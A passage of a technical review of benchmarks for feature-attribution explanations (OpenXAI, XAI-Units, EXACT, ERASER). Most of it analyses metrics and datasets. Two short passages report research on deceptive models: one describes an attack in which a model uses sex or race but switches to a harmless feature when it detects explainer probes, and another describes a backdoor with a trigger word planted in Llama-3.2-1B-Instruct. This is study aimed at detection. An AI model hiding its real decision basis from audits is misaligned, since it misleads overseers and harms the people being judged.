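- signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.

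The other two metrics use all the features. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings.

The reported scores for the first four metrics seem to average over K up to about a quarter of the number of features, although the appendix says they average over every possible K. For random rankings of HELOC's 23 features, averaging over every K would give a feature agreement of about 0.52, while averaging over K from 1 to 6 gives 0.152. The reported figure is 0.149. The same rule fits the random scores on the other tables.

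All six metrics ignore the size of the attributions. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, point out that an explanation of a two-feature model gets the same scores whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01, 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.02 and 0.01. Yet one coefficient is 99 times the other in the first model, and the two are almost equal in the second.

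On the HELOC table with logistic regression, the methods fall into two groups. PGI and PGU are the noise tests described further below.

| Method | Rank correlation | Feature agreement | Sign agreement | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.098 |
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
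| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.096 |

The perfect scores follow from algebra. If p is the predicted probability and $w_i$ the coefficient of feature i, the gradient of a logistic regression is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,w_i$$

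The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradient always has the same ranking and signs as the coefficients. SmoothGrad averages gradients of this form, so its ranking and signs are the same too. The three perfect methods would therefore get the same scores on any table, and they do, apart from deviations of 0.002 or less on Adult Income.

Integrated Gradients belongs in this group only because Agarwal and colleagues switched off its last step, which multiplies the average gradient by each feature's distance from the baseline. The average gradient alone again gives the coefficients. With the last step on and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients ranks the features of a logistic regression exactly as Gradient x Input does, so its rank correlation on HELOC would have been 0.291 instead of 1.000.

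SHAP also returns contributions, and it appears to have measured them from zero, judging by its sign agreement scores. After rescaling, features are almost never negative, so a contribution measured from zero has the same sign as the coefficient, whereas one measured from the average has the opposite sign whenever a person's value is below average. SHAP's sign agreement equals its feature agreement, so practically every top feature it shares with the coefficients has the right sign, while random attributions get about half of the signs wrong. Captum, the library that supplied SHAP for the benchmark, uses zero as its default baseline.

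The pattern is similar on the other real tables. LIME's rank correlation with the coefficients is at least 0.876, while those of SHAP and Gradient x Input are at most 0.320 and sometimes slightly below zero. These two come close to LIME only on the synthetic table, at 0.868 and 0.895.

### One applicant, two rankings

Suppose a logistic regression approves loans using income a and debt b, both scaled from 0 to 1, and the weighted sum that it converts into a probability is

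$$2a - b$$

An applicant with a low income, a = 0.1, and a high debt, b = 0.9, gets a sum of −0.7, which corresponds to a 33% probability of approval. Income ranks first by coefficient size, since its coefficient is 2 and debt's is −1. But debt ranks first by the size of its contribution measured from zero, since it contributed −0.9 and income contributed 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

Both rankings are correct. Raising the applicant's income by a tenth of its range would add 0.2 to the sum, while lowering her debt by a tenth of its range would add only 0.1. But relative to a baseline of no income and no debt, her debt lowers the sum far more than her income raises it. OpenXAI would give these contributions a rank correlation of −1, the worst possible score. If the baseline were instead an average applicant at (0.5, 0.5), the contributions would be −0.8 for income and −0.4 for debt, and income would rank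 first again. The score of a method that returns contributions therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the method.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, object that OpenXAI uses one coefficient vector as the right answer for every person in a table. In their view, this promotes methods that "cannot explain individual predictions". Their examples are pairs of COMPAS defendants who differ in at most two features but receive different predictions. When age and length of stay changed, SHAP's attributions changed too, but those from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not. They argue that a feature should count as important if changing it reverses the decision.

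These authors have a stake in the matter because they propose their own method. It fits one sum of single-feature functions to a model's outputs across the whole table, hiding random features during fitting, and its results resemble SHAP's. They declined to report OpenXAI's official scores for it and instead used the benchmark's models to compare behaviour and running time. For 36,177 explanations of the Adult Income network, SHAP took 1,669 seconds and their method took under 3 seconds.

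The objection is partly overstated. In a logistic regression, the relative sensitivities are the same for everyone, and an explanation that made them vary would be wrong about the model. Gradients and LIME also don't always give constant answers, because the slopes of a neural network differ from one input to another. The coefficients are the right standard for someone who wants to know which small change would affect the output most, because that depends on the sensitivities.

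The objection does hold against scoring SHAP by the same standard. SHAP's contributions describe how a person's values produced the output relative to a baseline, which is equally legitimate to want to know. OpenXAI scores them as poor estimates of the model's coefficients $w_i$, which SHAP does not estimate. A fairer benchmark would compare slopes with $w_i$ and contributions with $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Yeh and colleagues recommended the same separation for infidelity.

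### Small noise also measures sensitivity

For models without readable coefficients, OpenXAI has the prediction gap on important features (PGI). It adds Gaussian noise to the k features that the explanation ranks highest, holds the others fixed, and averages the change in the predicted probability over 100 noisy copies x′:

$$\mathrm{PGI}(x, f, e_x, k) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\big]$$

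Here $e_x$ is the explanation of the prediction f(x). The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula but adds the noise to all the features outside the top k. A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Agarwal and colleagues again combine the results for different values of k into one score.

PGI looks like an independent check on the coefficient scores, since it uses only the model's outputs. But if the noise is small, the output changes by about the sum of each gradient times the noise in that feature. With noise of standard deviation σ and gradients $g_i$, the expected gap is

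$$\mathrm{PGI} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i^2}$$

This is largest when the top k features are those with the largest gradients, so no explanation can beat the plain gradient when the noise is small enough. For a logistic regression with continuous features, the result holds for noise of any size, because a larger change in the weighted sum always means a larger change in the probability.

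In the loan example, adding OpenXAI's noise of 0.1 to income changes the probability of approval by about 0.035, while adding it to debt changes the probability by about 0.018. PGI therefore ranks income first, as the coefficients do. A test that set each feature to zero would rank debt first, because setting debt to zero raises the probability by 0.22, while setting income to zero lowers it by 0.04.

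On HELOC, the methods therefore fall into the same two groups on PGI as on rank correlation, and PGI adds little evidence about which group is better. Rawal and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They treat PGI as a measure of how well a linear formula predicts the model's outputs when Gaussian noise is added to the input. LIME fits almost exactly such a formula, and its answer approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks. SHAP fits its formula to different points, where each feature takes either its actual or its average value. PGI uses only the order of the features, so the match with LIME is looser than this argument suggests, but the formula above leads to the same preference.

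Results for neural networks vary more. On the Adult Income network, plain gradients have a PGI of 0.230, while SHAP has 0.068, no better than random attributions at 0.069. On the German Credit network, the order reverses, with Gradient x Input at 0.065 and SHAP at 0.063, against 0.056 for both plain gradients and LIME. Converting the categories in the German Credit data into yes-or-no columns turns its 20 features into 60, most of them yes-or-no. OpenXAI flips these columns with a probability of about 8% instead of adding noise. A flip moves a feature across its whole range, so the gradient may predict its effect badly. A flip from 1 to 0 also removes exactly the contribution that SHAP and Gradient x Input measure. This may be why they do better here.

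Small noise also reveals little where a model's output is flat. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if the first of two features is positive and 0 otherwise. At the point (2, 2), only the first feature matters, but a little noise in either feature leaves the output at 1, so PGI is zero for both possible rankings. Larger noise separates the two rankings but produces more points unlike any in the data. OpenXAI uses probabilities rather than yes-or-no outputs, which helps except where the probability is nearly constant.

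Artificial inputs also make the scores open to manipulation. Rawal and colleagues tested this with an existing attack, in which a model uses sex or race to make decisions about real people but switches to a harmless feature when an input looks like one of the altered copies that LIME or SHAP makes. The explanations then name the harmless feature. A sound metric should score them below an explanation that names the real one. PGI can fail to do this because, like LIME, it runs the model on artificial inputs, which can trigger the switch. Across ten combinations of data and attack, PGI failed three times and PGU seven times. In one German Credit test, PGI was 0.148 for the harmless feature and 0.032 for sex, which decided every real case.

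Their alternative, AXE, uses only real rows. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the rows most similar to the applicant on those features alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for those rows predict its output for her. AXE passed all ten tests. But it measures how well a feature predicts the output, so, like observational Shapley values, it can give a high score to an explanation that includes a postcode column the model doesn't use.

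### Stability and the size of the noise

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. OpenXAI's main measure, relative input stability (RIS), divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input, and takes the worst case over nearby inputs x′ that receive the same predicted class:

$$\mathrm{RIS} = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert e_x\rVert}\;\max_{x'}\;\frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'}\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

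Lower values are better, despite the name. One variant replaces the change in the input with the change in the network's internal representation, and the other uses the change in its output. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced all three measures in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They argue that a network can assign two nearly identical inputs the same class while processing them differently, and that the explanations should then differ too. They also prove that the input measure cannot exceed the representation measure times a factor that depends partly on how steeply the network's first layer responds to its input.

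*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites another definition of stability, which considers only minor changes to unimportant features, whereas OpenXAI adds noise to all features. Stability measures cannot identify a good explanation on their own, since a method that returned the same numbers for every input would be perfectly stable.

OpenXAI reports the natural logarithm of the average RIS, so a difference of 2.3 means a factor of ten. These are the scores on COMPAS:

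| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.11 | 13.11 |
| Plain gradient | 2.33 | 4.68 |
| Gradient x Input | 2.41 | 4.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.49 | 3.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.39 | 17.33 |
| SHAP | 10.02 | 10.55 |
| LIME | 10.64 | 15.23 |

The three methods with poor scores on the logistic regression, LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, are the ones that draw random samples, so each run gives slightly different numbers even for the same input. Agarwal and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001 to the inputs, and RIS divides any difference between the explanations by this change. In the loan example, a sampling error equal to 1% of the explanation's length would produce an RIS of about 640, or 6.5 on the logarithmic scale, even if the correct explanation had not changed.

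SmoothGrad is a good test of whether sampling error explains the poor scores. With unlimited samples, it would be a local average of the plain gradient, and for a logistic regression the two would be about equally stable. Yet SmoothGrad's average RIS is more than 8,000 times the plain gradient's. Because the model is the same and the gradients are smooth, the random samples are the only plausible cause. The sampling errors needed to explain SHAP's and LIME's scores are also reasonable in size. SHAP's RIS is about 5% of the random baseline's and LIME's is about 8%, which would require errors of a few per cent to perhaps a fifth of an explanation's length.

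The scores therefore depend heavily on the amount of noise. In the earlier paper on stability, Agarwal and colleagues used noise of 0.05, which is 5,000 times larger. At that level, sampling error of the same size would count for 5,000 times less, which would lower a score by 8.5. On COMPAS with logistic regression, this would bring SHAP to about 1.5, LIME to 2.1 and SmoothGrad to 2.9, in the same range as the plain gradient's 2.33. The earlier experiments fit this calculation, since they found SmoothGrad the most stable method on the representation and output measures. However, they also used a smaller network and a slightly different formula, so they don't isolate the effect of noise.

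Sampling error doesn't explain everything in the network results. On the synthetic table, SmoothGrad scores 31.27 on the network, against 11.58 for random attributions. Random attributions already change completely from one input to the next, so a score far above theirs requires an explanation to change by many times its own length. The likely cause is the division by $\lVert e_x\rVert$, because a network that is almost certain of its answer has gradients close to zero. The reported standard error of 1.00 is also what one would expect if a single test row supplied nearly the whole average. A median would be more informative here than the mean.

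Users have reason to care if a method gives different numbers each time it runs. Repeating the explanation on an unchanged input would measure this variation directly. RIS mixes it with the explanation's response to a changed input, in proportions that depend on the noise setting.

### Comparing groups of people

OpenXAI also checks whether explanations are equally good for different groups, such as men and women. For any of its faithfulness or stability metrics, it averages the scores within each group and takes the difference. Agarwal and colleagues present results for PGU on German Credit and Adult Income, and find the most notable gaps for Gradient x Input and SHAP on Adult Income. These gaps don't show whether the model itself treats the groups equally, because a model can treat two groups unequally while its explanations are equally accurate for both, or treat them equally while its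 explanations are more accurate for one.

But a difference in PGU is hard to interpret, because the metric also depends on how close a prediction is to 50%. For the loan applicant with a weighted sum of −0.7, the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient is 0.22. For an applicant with a sum of −3, who has a 5% probability of approval, it is 0.045. The same noise changes the second applicant's probability about a fifth as much, so her PGU is lower even if the two explanations are equally accurate. On Adult Income, a group with few predicted high earners could have a lower PGU for this reason alone. Dividing each person's PGU by the effect of noise on all the features would remove much of the problem. The agreement metrics avoid it for logistic regression because they use only ranks and signs.

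### From OpenXAI's tables to BEExAI

Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons for starting with tabular data. Many of the decisions that most need explaining, such as those about loans, diagnoses and bail, use it. Researchers also did not yet know which methods did well on which metrics even for small tables, and the team wanted to settle that before moving to images and text, which have far more features. They say their metrics are general enough for other data types, and they planned to add text, images and concept-based methods in the next release.

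That release does not seem to have appeared. The OpenXAI README gives the version as 0.0.0 and doesn't mention text or image data. The only data example in OpenXAI's *quick start* is the German Credit table. SourcePulse's *OpenXAI by AI4LIFE-GROUP*, an undated third-party listing, describes the project as three years old and its code as last changed a year earlier.

Sithakoul's BEExAI instead extended the range of models and tasks, still using only tabular data. OpenXAI covers only predictions with two possible classes. BEExAI adds classification with more than two classes and regression, where the model predicts a quantity such as a house price. It uses about 50 datasets, with up to 359 features and over 750,000 rows. To guard against weak models, it leaves out ten regression datasets on which models explained less than 30% of the variation. OpenXAI takes no such precaution for German Credit.

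The published results cover neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Including XGBoost is useful because tree models are common in work with tables. Their output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods can't explain it. LIME and SHAP still work because they need only the model's outputs. BEExAI also scores how concentrated an explanation is, on the grounds that people find a few high scores easier to interpret than many similar ones.

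Most of BEExAI's faithfulness metrics remove features by replacing them with a fixed value, which is zero in the published results. Sithakoul considers zero the most suitable value for neural networks because it tends to bring the prediction close to zero, but says its effect on the scores needs further study. That effect can be large. In the loan example, replacing the applicant's debt with zero changes her probability of approval five times as much as replacing her income, so this kind of test ranks the contributions above the coefficients, while OpenXAI's noise-based test ranks the coefficients higher.

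## Whether the trained model uses the planted answer

Neither of OpenXAI's standards supplies a correct explanation for a neural network, but researchers can try to plant one. They generate labels from a few chosen features, train a network on those labels, and count an explanation as correct if it identifies the chosen features. Those features explain the labels, but the network may have learned to predict the labels in another way.

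### From the labels to the model

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised this problem for benchmarks of graph models. The reasoning behind such benchmarks has four steps:

1. The researcher generated the labels from features A and B alone.
2. The trained model predicts the labels accurately on new data.
3. Therefore the model bases its predictions on A and B.
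4. Therefore a correct explanation of the model names A and B.

The third step does not follow from the first two. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a table that has two more features, C and D, which are correlated with A and B respectively. A model can then use C and D and still be very accurate.

Suppose all four features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is positive when A + B is above zero. C has a correlation of ρ with A, D has the same correlation with B, and the two pairs are independent of each other. A model that predicts a positive label whenever C + D is above zero is right with probability

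$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

which is 95.5% for ρ = 0.99. A correct explanation of this model names C and D and scores zero against the planted answer. A faulty method that named A and B would get full marks, so the benchmark would rank the worse method first.

Training would probably favour A and B in this example, since they predict the label perfectly. But if C were an exact copy of A, no accuracy figure could show whether the model used A or C.

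An experiment in *XAI-Units* uses images whose label depends on a shape pasted onto a textured background. In one dataset, every shape appears equally often on every background, while in the other, certain shapes tend to appear on certain backgrounds. A convolutional network trained on the first dataset averaged 86% accuracy, and three attribution methods placed about 95% of their total importance on the shape. With the second dataset, accuracy averaged 93% and the share on the shape fell to about 50%. The network had probably learned to use the background too. If so, a benchmark that accepts only the shape would roughly halve the scores of methods that correctly described the network. Swapping the backgrounds and checking whether the predictions change would test this without relying on the explanations.

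Faber and colleagues ran experiments on three kinds of synthetic graph, named infection, community and saturation in their code. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a later benchmark for graphs, reports that the study covered five explanation methods and that its networks were 81% to 100% accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues also direct the objection at XAI-Bench. It mostly misses, because XAI-Bench's scores come from the trained model's outputs.

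### Separate clusters with independent features

Agarwal and colleagues tried to repair the argument with SynthGauss, the generator that produced OpenXAI's synthetic table. It draws points in ten clusters, each with its own labelling rule. With 20 features, the first cluster is centred at 6 on the first feature and 0 on all the others, the second at 6 on the second feature and 0 on the others, and so on. Within a cluster, the features vary independently, each with a variance of 1, so no feature can stand in for another as C did for A.

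Each cluster k has a mask, which switches each feature on with a probability of 25%, and a weight between −1 and 1 for each feature. The generator computes

$$z = \sum_{j} m_{kj}\, w_{kj}\, x_j$$

where m is 1 for features that are switched on and 0 for the rest. A point gets a label of 1 if its z is above the median for the whole table. The planted explanation for every point in the cluster is the mask.

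Theorem 1 in the OpenXAI paper states that if the features are independent, the clusters are well separated and each cluster has a unique explanation, then the most accurate model will follow those explanations. The proof supposes that the most accurate model uses different top features in some cluster. One can then construct a second model that uses the right features. Agarwal and colleagues say this model will be more accurate than the first, which would contradict the assumption that the first is the most accurate. But they don't show that it will be more accurate, and if it might only match the first model's accuracy, the contradiction doesn't follow.

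SynthGauss can produce such ties. Take the first cluster and suppose that its rule is

$$z = 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 - 0.5x_3$$

Since $x_1$ is centred at 6, z has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the median for the table is near zero, only about one in 100,000 points from this cluster falls below it. The table has 5,000 rows, or about 500 per cluster, so every point in this one almost certainly has the same label. A model that always predicts 1 there makes no mistakes, even though the planted explanation lists three features.

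This happens only when the mask includes the feature the cluster is centred on and that feature has a fairly large weight. With OpenXAI's settings, about one cluster in seven should have at least 97% of its points in one class. In most other clusters the labels are split more evenly, so a constant prediction would do badly.

The theorem has another gap, because accuracy depends only on whether the predicted probability is above 50%, while attributions explain the probability itself. For example, a model could output 0.75 + 0.2 sin(x₂₀) for points that the rule labels 1 and 0.25 + 0.2 sin(x₂₀) for the others. It would always predict the right label, but its gradient would be zero for every feature except x₂₀ everywhere but at the boundary between the classes, even in clusters where the mask leaves x₂₀ out. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this model, but requiring the highest accuracy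 does not rule it out.

The features are also independent only within a cluster. Across the whole dataset, a point with a value near 6 on the first feature almost certainly has values near 0 on the next nine. A model has to use this information to identify the cluster and apply the right rule, but in three-quarters of clusters, on average, the mask leaves out the feature that identifies the cluster. A gradient taken in the middle of such a cluster can correctly be zero for that feature. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero may correctly give it credit, because moving the feature to zero takes the point out of the cluster. The mask, like OpenXAI's coefficients, is therefore better suited to judging explanations that measure slopes than those that measure contributions.

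The models that come with OpenXAI are less accurate than they could be. The labels contain no random noise, so a model could score 100%, but the neural network reaches 90.32%. A model with that accuracy can still depart greatly from the planted answer. For example, in a cluster centred at zero on both relevant features, with the rule $x_1 + 0.3x_2 > 0$, a model that ignores $x_2$ is still right 90.7% of the time.

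The logistic regression reaches 81.76% and has a single set of coefficients for all ten clusters, so it cannot match ten different explanations. This does not affect its agreement scores, which compare explanations with the regression's own coefficients, as on the real tables. For the neural network on this table, Agarwal and colleagues report only noise tests and stability. The published scores therefore do not seem to use the planted masks, and the weaknesses of Theorem 1 do not affect these scores.

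Perfect accuracy determines all of a model's decisions if the table contains every possible input. The University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* contain all 4,096 combinations of 12 yes-or-no features. In one of them, the label is positive when exactly one of the first two features is "yes". A network that gets all 4,096 rows right must use both features, and its decisions on those rows cannot depend on the other ten. The rows don't determine the network's output for values between yes and no, which matters for gradients and for removal operations that replace a feature with its average. The approach is also limited to small tables, because each extra feature doubles the number of rows.

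### Networks with weights chosen by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues, who built *XAI-Units*, object that Theorem 1 offers no guarantee for the imperfect models that training produces. They avoid training by choosing the weights of small networks themselves, so that each network computes a known rule exactly. They pair each network with a synthetic table that tests one kind of behaviour, much as programmers write a separate test for each function of a program. Four of the tests are:

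- **Weighted sum:** the output adds up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight.
- **Cancellation:** a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of another feature. For instance, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug against fever.
- **Interaction:** a category determines the weight of a number, as when salary counts for more in one age group than in another.
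- **Meaningful zero:** a value of zero affects the output, as a heart rate of zero should.

The correct attributions come from replacing features with a baseline value (zero in most of the tests), so they are contributions rather than slopes. Lee and colleagues ran each test with five random starts and repeated it on trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, first for the hand-built network and then for the trained one. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

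| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 |
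| LIME, plain linear fit | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 |

The interaction test measures the problem that Faber and colleagues described. Integrated Gradients has an error of zero on the hand-built network and 0.084 on the trained one, although the data and the planted answer are the same. Someone who saw only the second result might blame the method. Lee and colleagues attribute the generally higher errors on trained networks to the networks' imperfect fit to the rule.

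The opposite is true of gradient-based methods in the cancellation test. In the hand-built network, a conflict between two features switches off the hidden units that connect them to the output, so both features get a gradient of zero. A trained network probably spreads the same behaviour over many units, some of which stay active. The error of 0.175 therefore depends on how Lee and colleagues wired the network as well as on the correct rule.

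They attribute the poor results of Kernel SHAP and LIME to the difficulty of fitting a linear formula to a nonlinear model. This may explain LIME's results, but it cannot fully explain Kernel SHAP's, because Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit with the right weights gives exact Shapley values even for nonlinear models. Shapley value sampling estimates the same values and has about an eighth of Kernel SHAP's error on the hand-built cancellation network. If both methods used the same baseline, most of that gap must come from how accurately they estimated the values, and running Kernel SHAP on more altered copies of the input should reduce it.

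Someone who knows exactly how a network works can still divide the credit for an interaction in more than one way. Suppose salary has a weight of 1 in the age group coded 0 and a weight of 3 in the age group coded 1. A client in the second group with a salary of 2 gets an output of 6. With a baseline of zero for both features, the Shapley values are 4 for salary and 2 for age group. One could also give all 6 to salary, because age group only sets its weight, and the credit would still add up to the output. Shapley value sampling has almost the same error on the hand-built interaction networks (0.073) as on the trained ones (0.074). These errors may reflect a different division of credit rather than a mistake.

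Hand-built networks are especially useful for finding faults in software. In another test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they don't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, should assign these features zero importance. On the hand-built network, the version in the Captum library had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the probabilities instead of the class scores, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it. On the trained network, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, lower than that of most other methods, so a test on trained networks alone would probably have missed the fault.

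They also planted a behaviour in the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by training it to give a fixed reply whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. In a version that responded reliably, deleting one word at a time assigned all the importance to the trigger, while Integrated Gradients assigned it only 4%. In a version that responded less reliably, no method assigned the trigger more than 8%. As with any trained network, the planted answer alone is not enough to determine whether the low scores in the second version come from the methods or from the model.

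Nobody deploys networks like the hand-built ones, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that success on them does not guarantee success on real models. Users learn more from a failure, because a method that gets wrong a ten-feature rule the network is known to follow has a weakness that could also appear in larger models.

### Features that help a model without predicting the outcome

In the examples so far, the model might not use the planted features. A benchmark can also go wrong when the model uses them correctly but also uses features that the planted answer leaves out. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a platform for testing explanations of image classifiers, focuses on suppressor variables, which are features that have no statistical relation to the outcome but help a model by removing noise from another feature.

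For example, suppose repayment depends only on an applicant's long-term savings, s, which the lender cannot see. The lender sees her bank balance, which also includes money left over from her last pay, n, and a second column records that leftover money:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

If s and n are independent, $x_2$ alone doesn't help predict repayment. But subtracting it from the balance gives the exact savings, so the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, with weights of 1 and −1. When s and n are Gaussian with mean 0 and equal variance, the balance alone correctly predicts whether savings are above average in 75% of cases, and the two columns together do so in every case.

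Clark and colleagues count only features like $x_1$ as correct. In their main datasets, each image combines a T-shaped or L-shaped block pattern, as in Tetris, with a noisy background, and the pattern's pixels are the correct ones. In some versions they smooth the background, so neighbouring pixels have similar noise. A pixel beside the pattern then acts like $x_2$, because it helps the model estimate how much of a pattern pixel's brightness is noise. Another dataset has scans of healthy brains with artificial round or irregular lesions, and the tissue around a lesion can help the model in the same way.

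They report that popular methods often fail to beat random baselines in these tests, and that smoothed backgrounds lower the scores. Some methods also do worse than simple edge detectors, which outline shapes without using the model. Such a filter can score well only because the standard gives credit for finding the visible pattern, whether or not the model relies on it.

The savings model shows how a correct explanation could score no better than chance. One metric in *EXACT* is the share of total importance that falls on the planted features. The weights 1 and −1 put half of their total size on $x_1$, which is also the average for two random weights. Yet the weights 1 and −1 describe the model perfectly. If the lender changed the entry in the second column, the prediction would change by the same amount in the opposite direction. An explanation that gave $x_2$ no importance would be wrong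 by the definition of faithfulness used for the other benchmarks.

Clark and colleagues accept that suppressors are useful to a model, but they worry that users will misread the explanation. A doctor who sees healthy tissue highlighted may conclude that it shows signs of disease, when the model is only using it to correct for differences between brains. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns how a feature relates to the outcome rather than how the model uses it. Switching to observational Shapley values does not remove the conflict either. With standard Gaussian s and n, and an applicant with s = 1 and n = 2, the leftover pay has an observational value of −0.25 and an interventional value of −2.

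The share-based metric deals with one form of the objection from Faber and colleagues. A model may need only some of the pattern's pixels to recognise it, and Clark and colleagues say that an explanation naming only those pixels should count as equally correct. The metric does not penalise such an explanation for omitting the other pixels, but it still penalises any importance placed on suppressors.

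### Exact importances from a readable model

A planted answer is unnecessary if people can read a trained model directly. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, an explainable boosting machine, on a US health survey of 442,067 respondents to identify people who reported having had a heart attack. The model learns a curve for each feature and a surface for some pairs of features, then adds up the resulting values, so anyone can inspect each part of a prediction. With 37 features, it ranked a random person who reported a heart attack above a random person who did not 84.3% of the time, the same as XGBoost. A health service might use this model, unlike the hand-built networks.

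Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared each feature's overall importance in the model with the importance that explanation methods gave it. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of features and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Kernel SHAP's τ was 0.724 with a sample of 25 explanations and 0.870 with 500. LIME's τ stayed at about 0.63 however many explanations they used, so it put about 81% of feature pairs in the right order. About six of LIME's ten highest-ranked features were among the correct ten (an overlap score of 0.45).

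They describe this as a limitation of LIME as an estimator. But random error should shrink as the sample grows, so the plateau suggests that LIME was measuring something else. In this kind of model, a term's importance is usually the average size of its contribution. SHAP measures something close to that, whereas LIME can return slopes. In OpenXAI, where the standard was a set of slopes, LIME came near the top and SHAP near the bottom. The researchers also coded categories as whole numbers for LIME, which would distort its linear fit if LIME treated the codes as quantities.

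TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, reached 0.884 with 10,000 explanations, but it explained the XGBoost model, not the readable one. XGBoost is equally accurate but may rank the features differently, so even a perfect explanation of it could score below 1. The results for LIME and Kernel SHAP don't have this problem because both methods explained the model that supplied the correct ranking.

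## Text explanations: ERASER, deleted words and human rationales

The readable heart-attack model used a few columns, each with a fixed meaning. A film review or a medical article has hundreds or thousands of words, and each word's effect depends on the words around it. Benchmarks for text therefore instead check how the prediction changes when the words an explanation identifies as important are deleted, and whether people marked the same words as evidence. ERASER combined the two checks in 2019, and Sarpong and Commey still describe it as the standard evaluation for text classification.

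### Seven datasets with marked evidence

DeYoung and colleagues combined seven existing datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. Lengths below are in tokens (words and punctuation marks). Cohen's κ measures agreement between annotators, and is 1 when their marks are identical and 0 when the marks overlap only as much as expected by chance.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length | Agreement |
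|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome in a clinical trial | 4,761 | Not measured |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right | 303 | 0.73 |
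| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 |

Annotators marked phrases in the Movie Reviews dataset, which BAGEL later reused as graphs, and whole sentences in most of the other datasets. They often marked only enough evidence to justify the answer, so an explanation that highlighted other good evidence would look wrong.

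DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in some of the documents. Two fluent English speakers marked 200 film reviews, taking about five minutes each. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial articles, which took 31 minutes and cost $13 per article. The original marks cover about 7% of the text in the validation reviews, while the complete marks cover 19% in the 50 reviews that have them.

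### Scoring the explanation of one sentence

Take the review "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb". Suppose a model gives it a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explanation method selects the rationale "acting" and "superb". ERASER has two scores for faithfulness:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability of the class j that the model predicted for the full text x, r is the rationale, and $x \setminus r$ is the text with the rationale deleted. If the probability falls to 0.30 for "The plot is thin but the is truly", the comprehensiveness is 0.60. A high value is good because it means the deleted words mattered. If the probability is 0.85 for "acting superb" alone, the sufficiency is 0.05. Here a low value is better, since it means the selected words were nearly enough.

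An attribution gives every word a number, so the benchmark has to decide how many words to delete. One option is to take as many top-ranked words as people marked on average in that dataset. The other is to average over several cut-offs:

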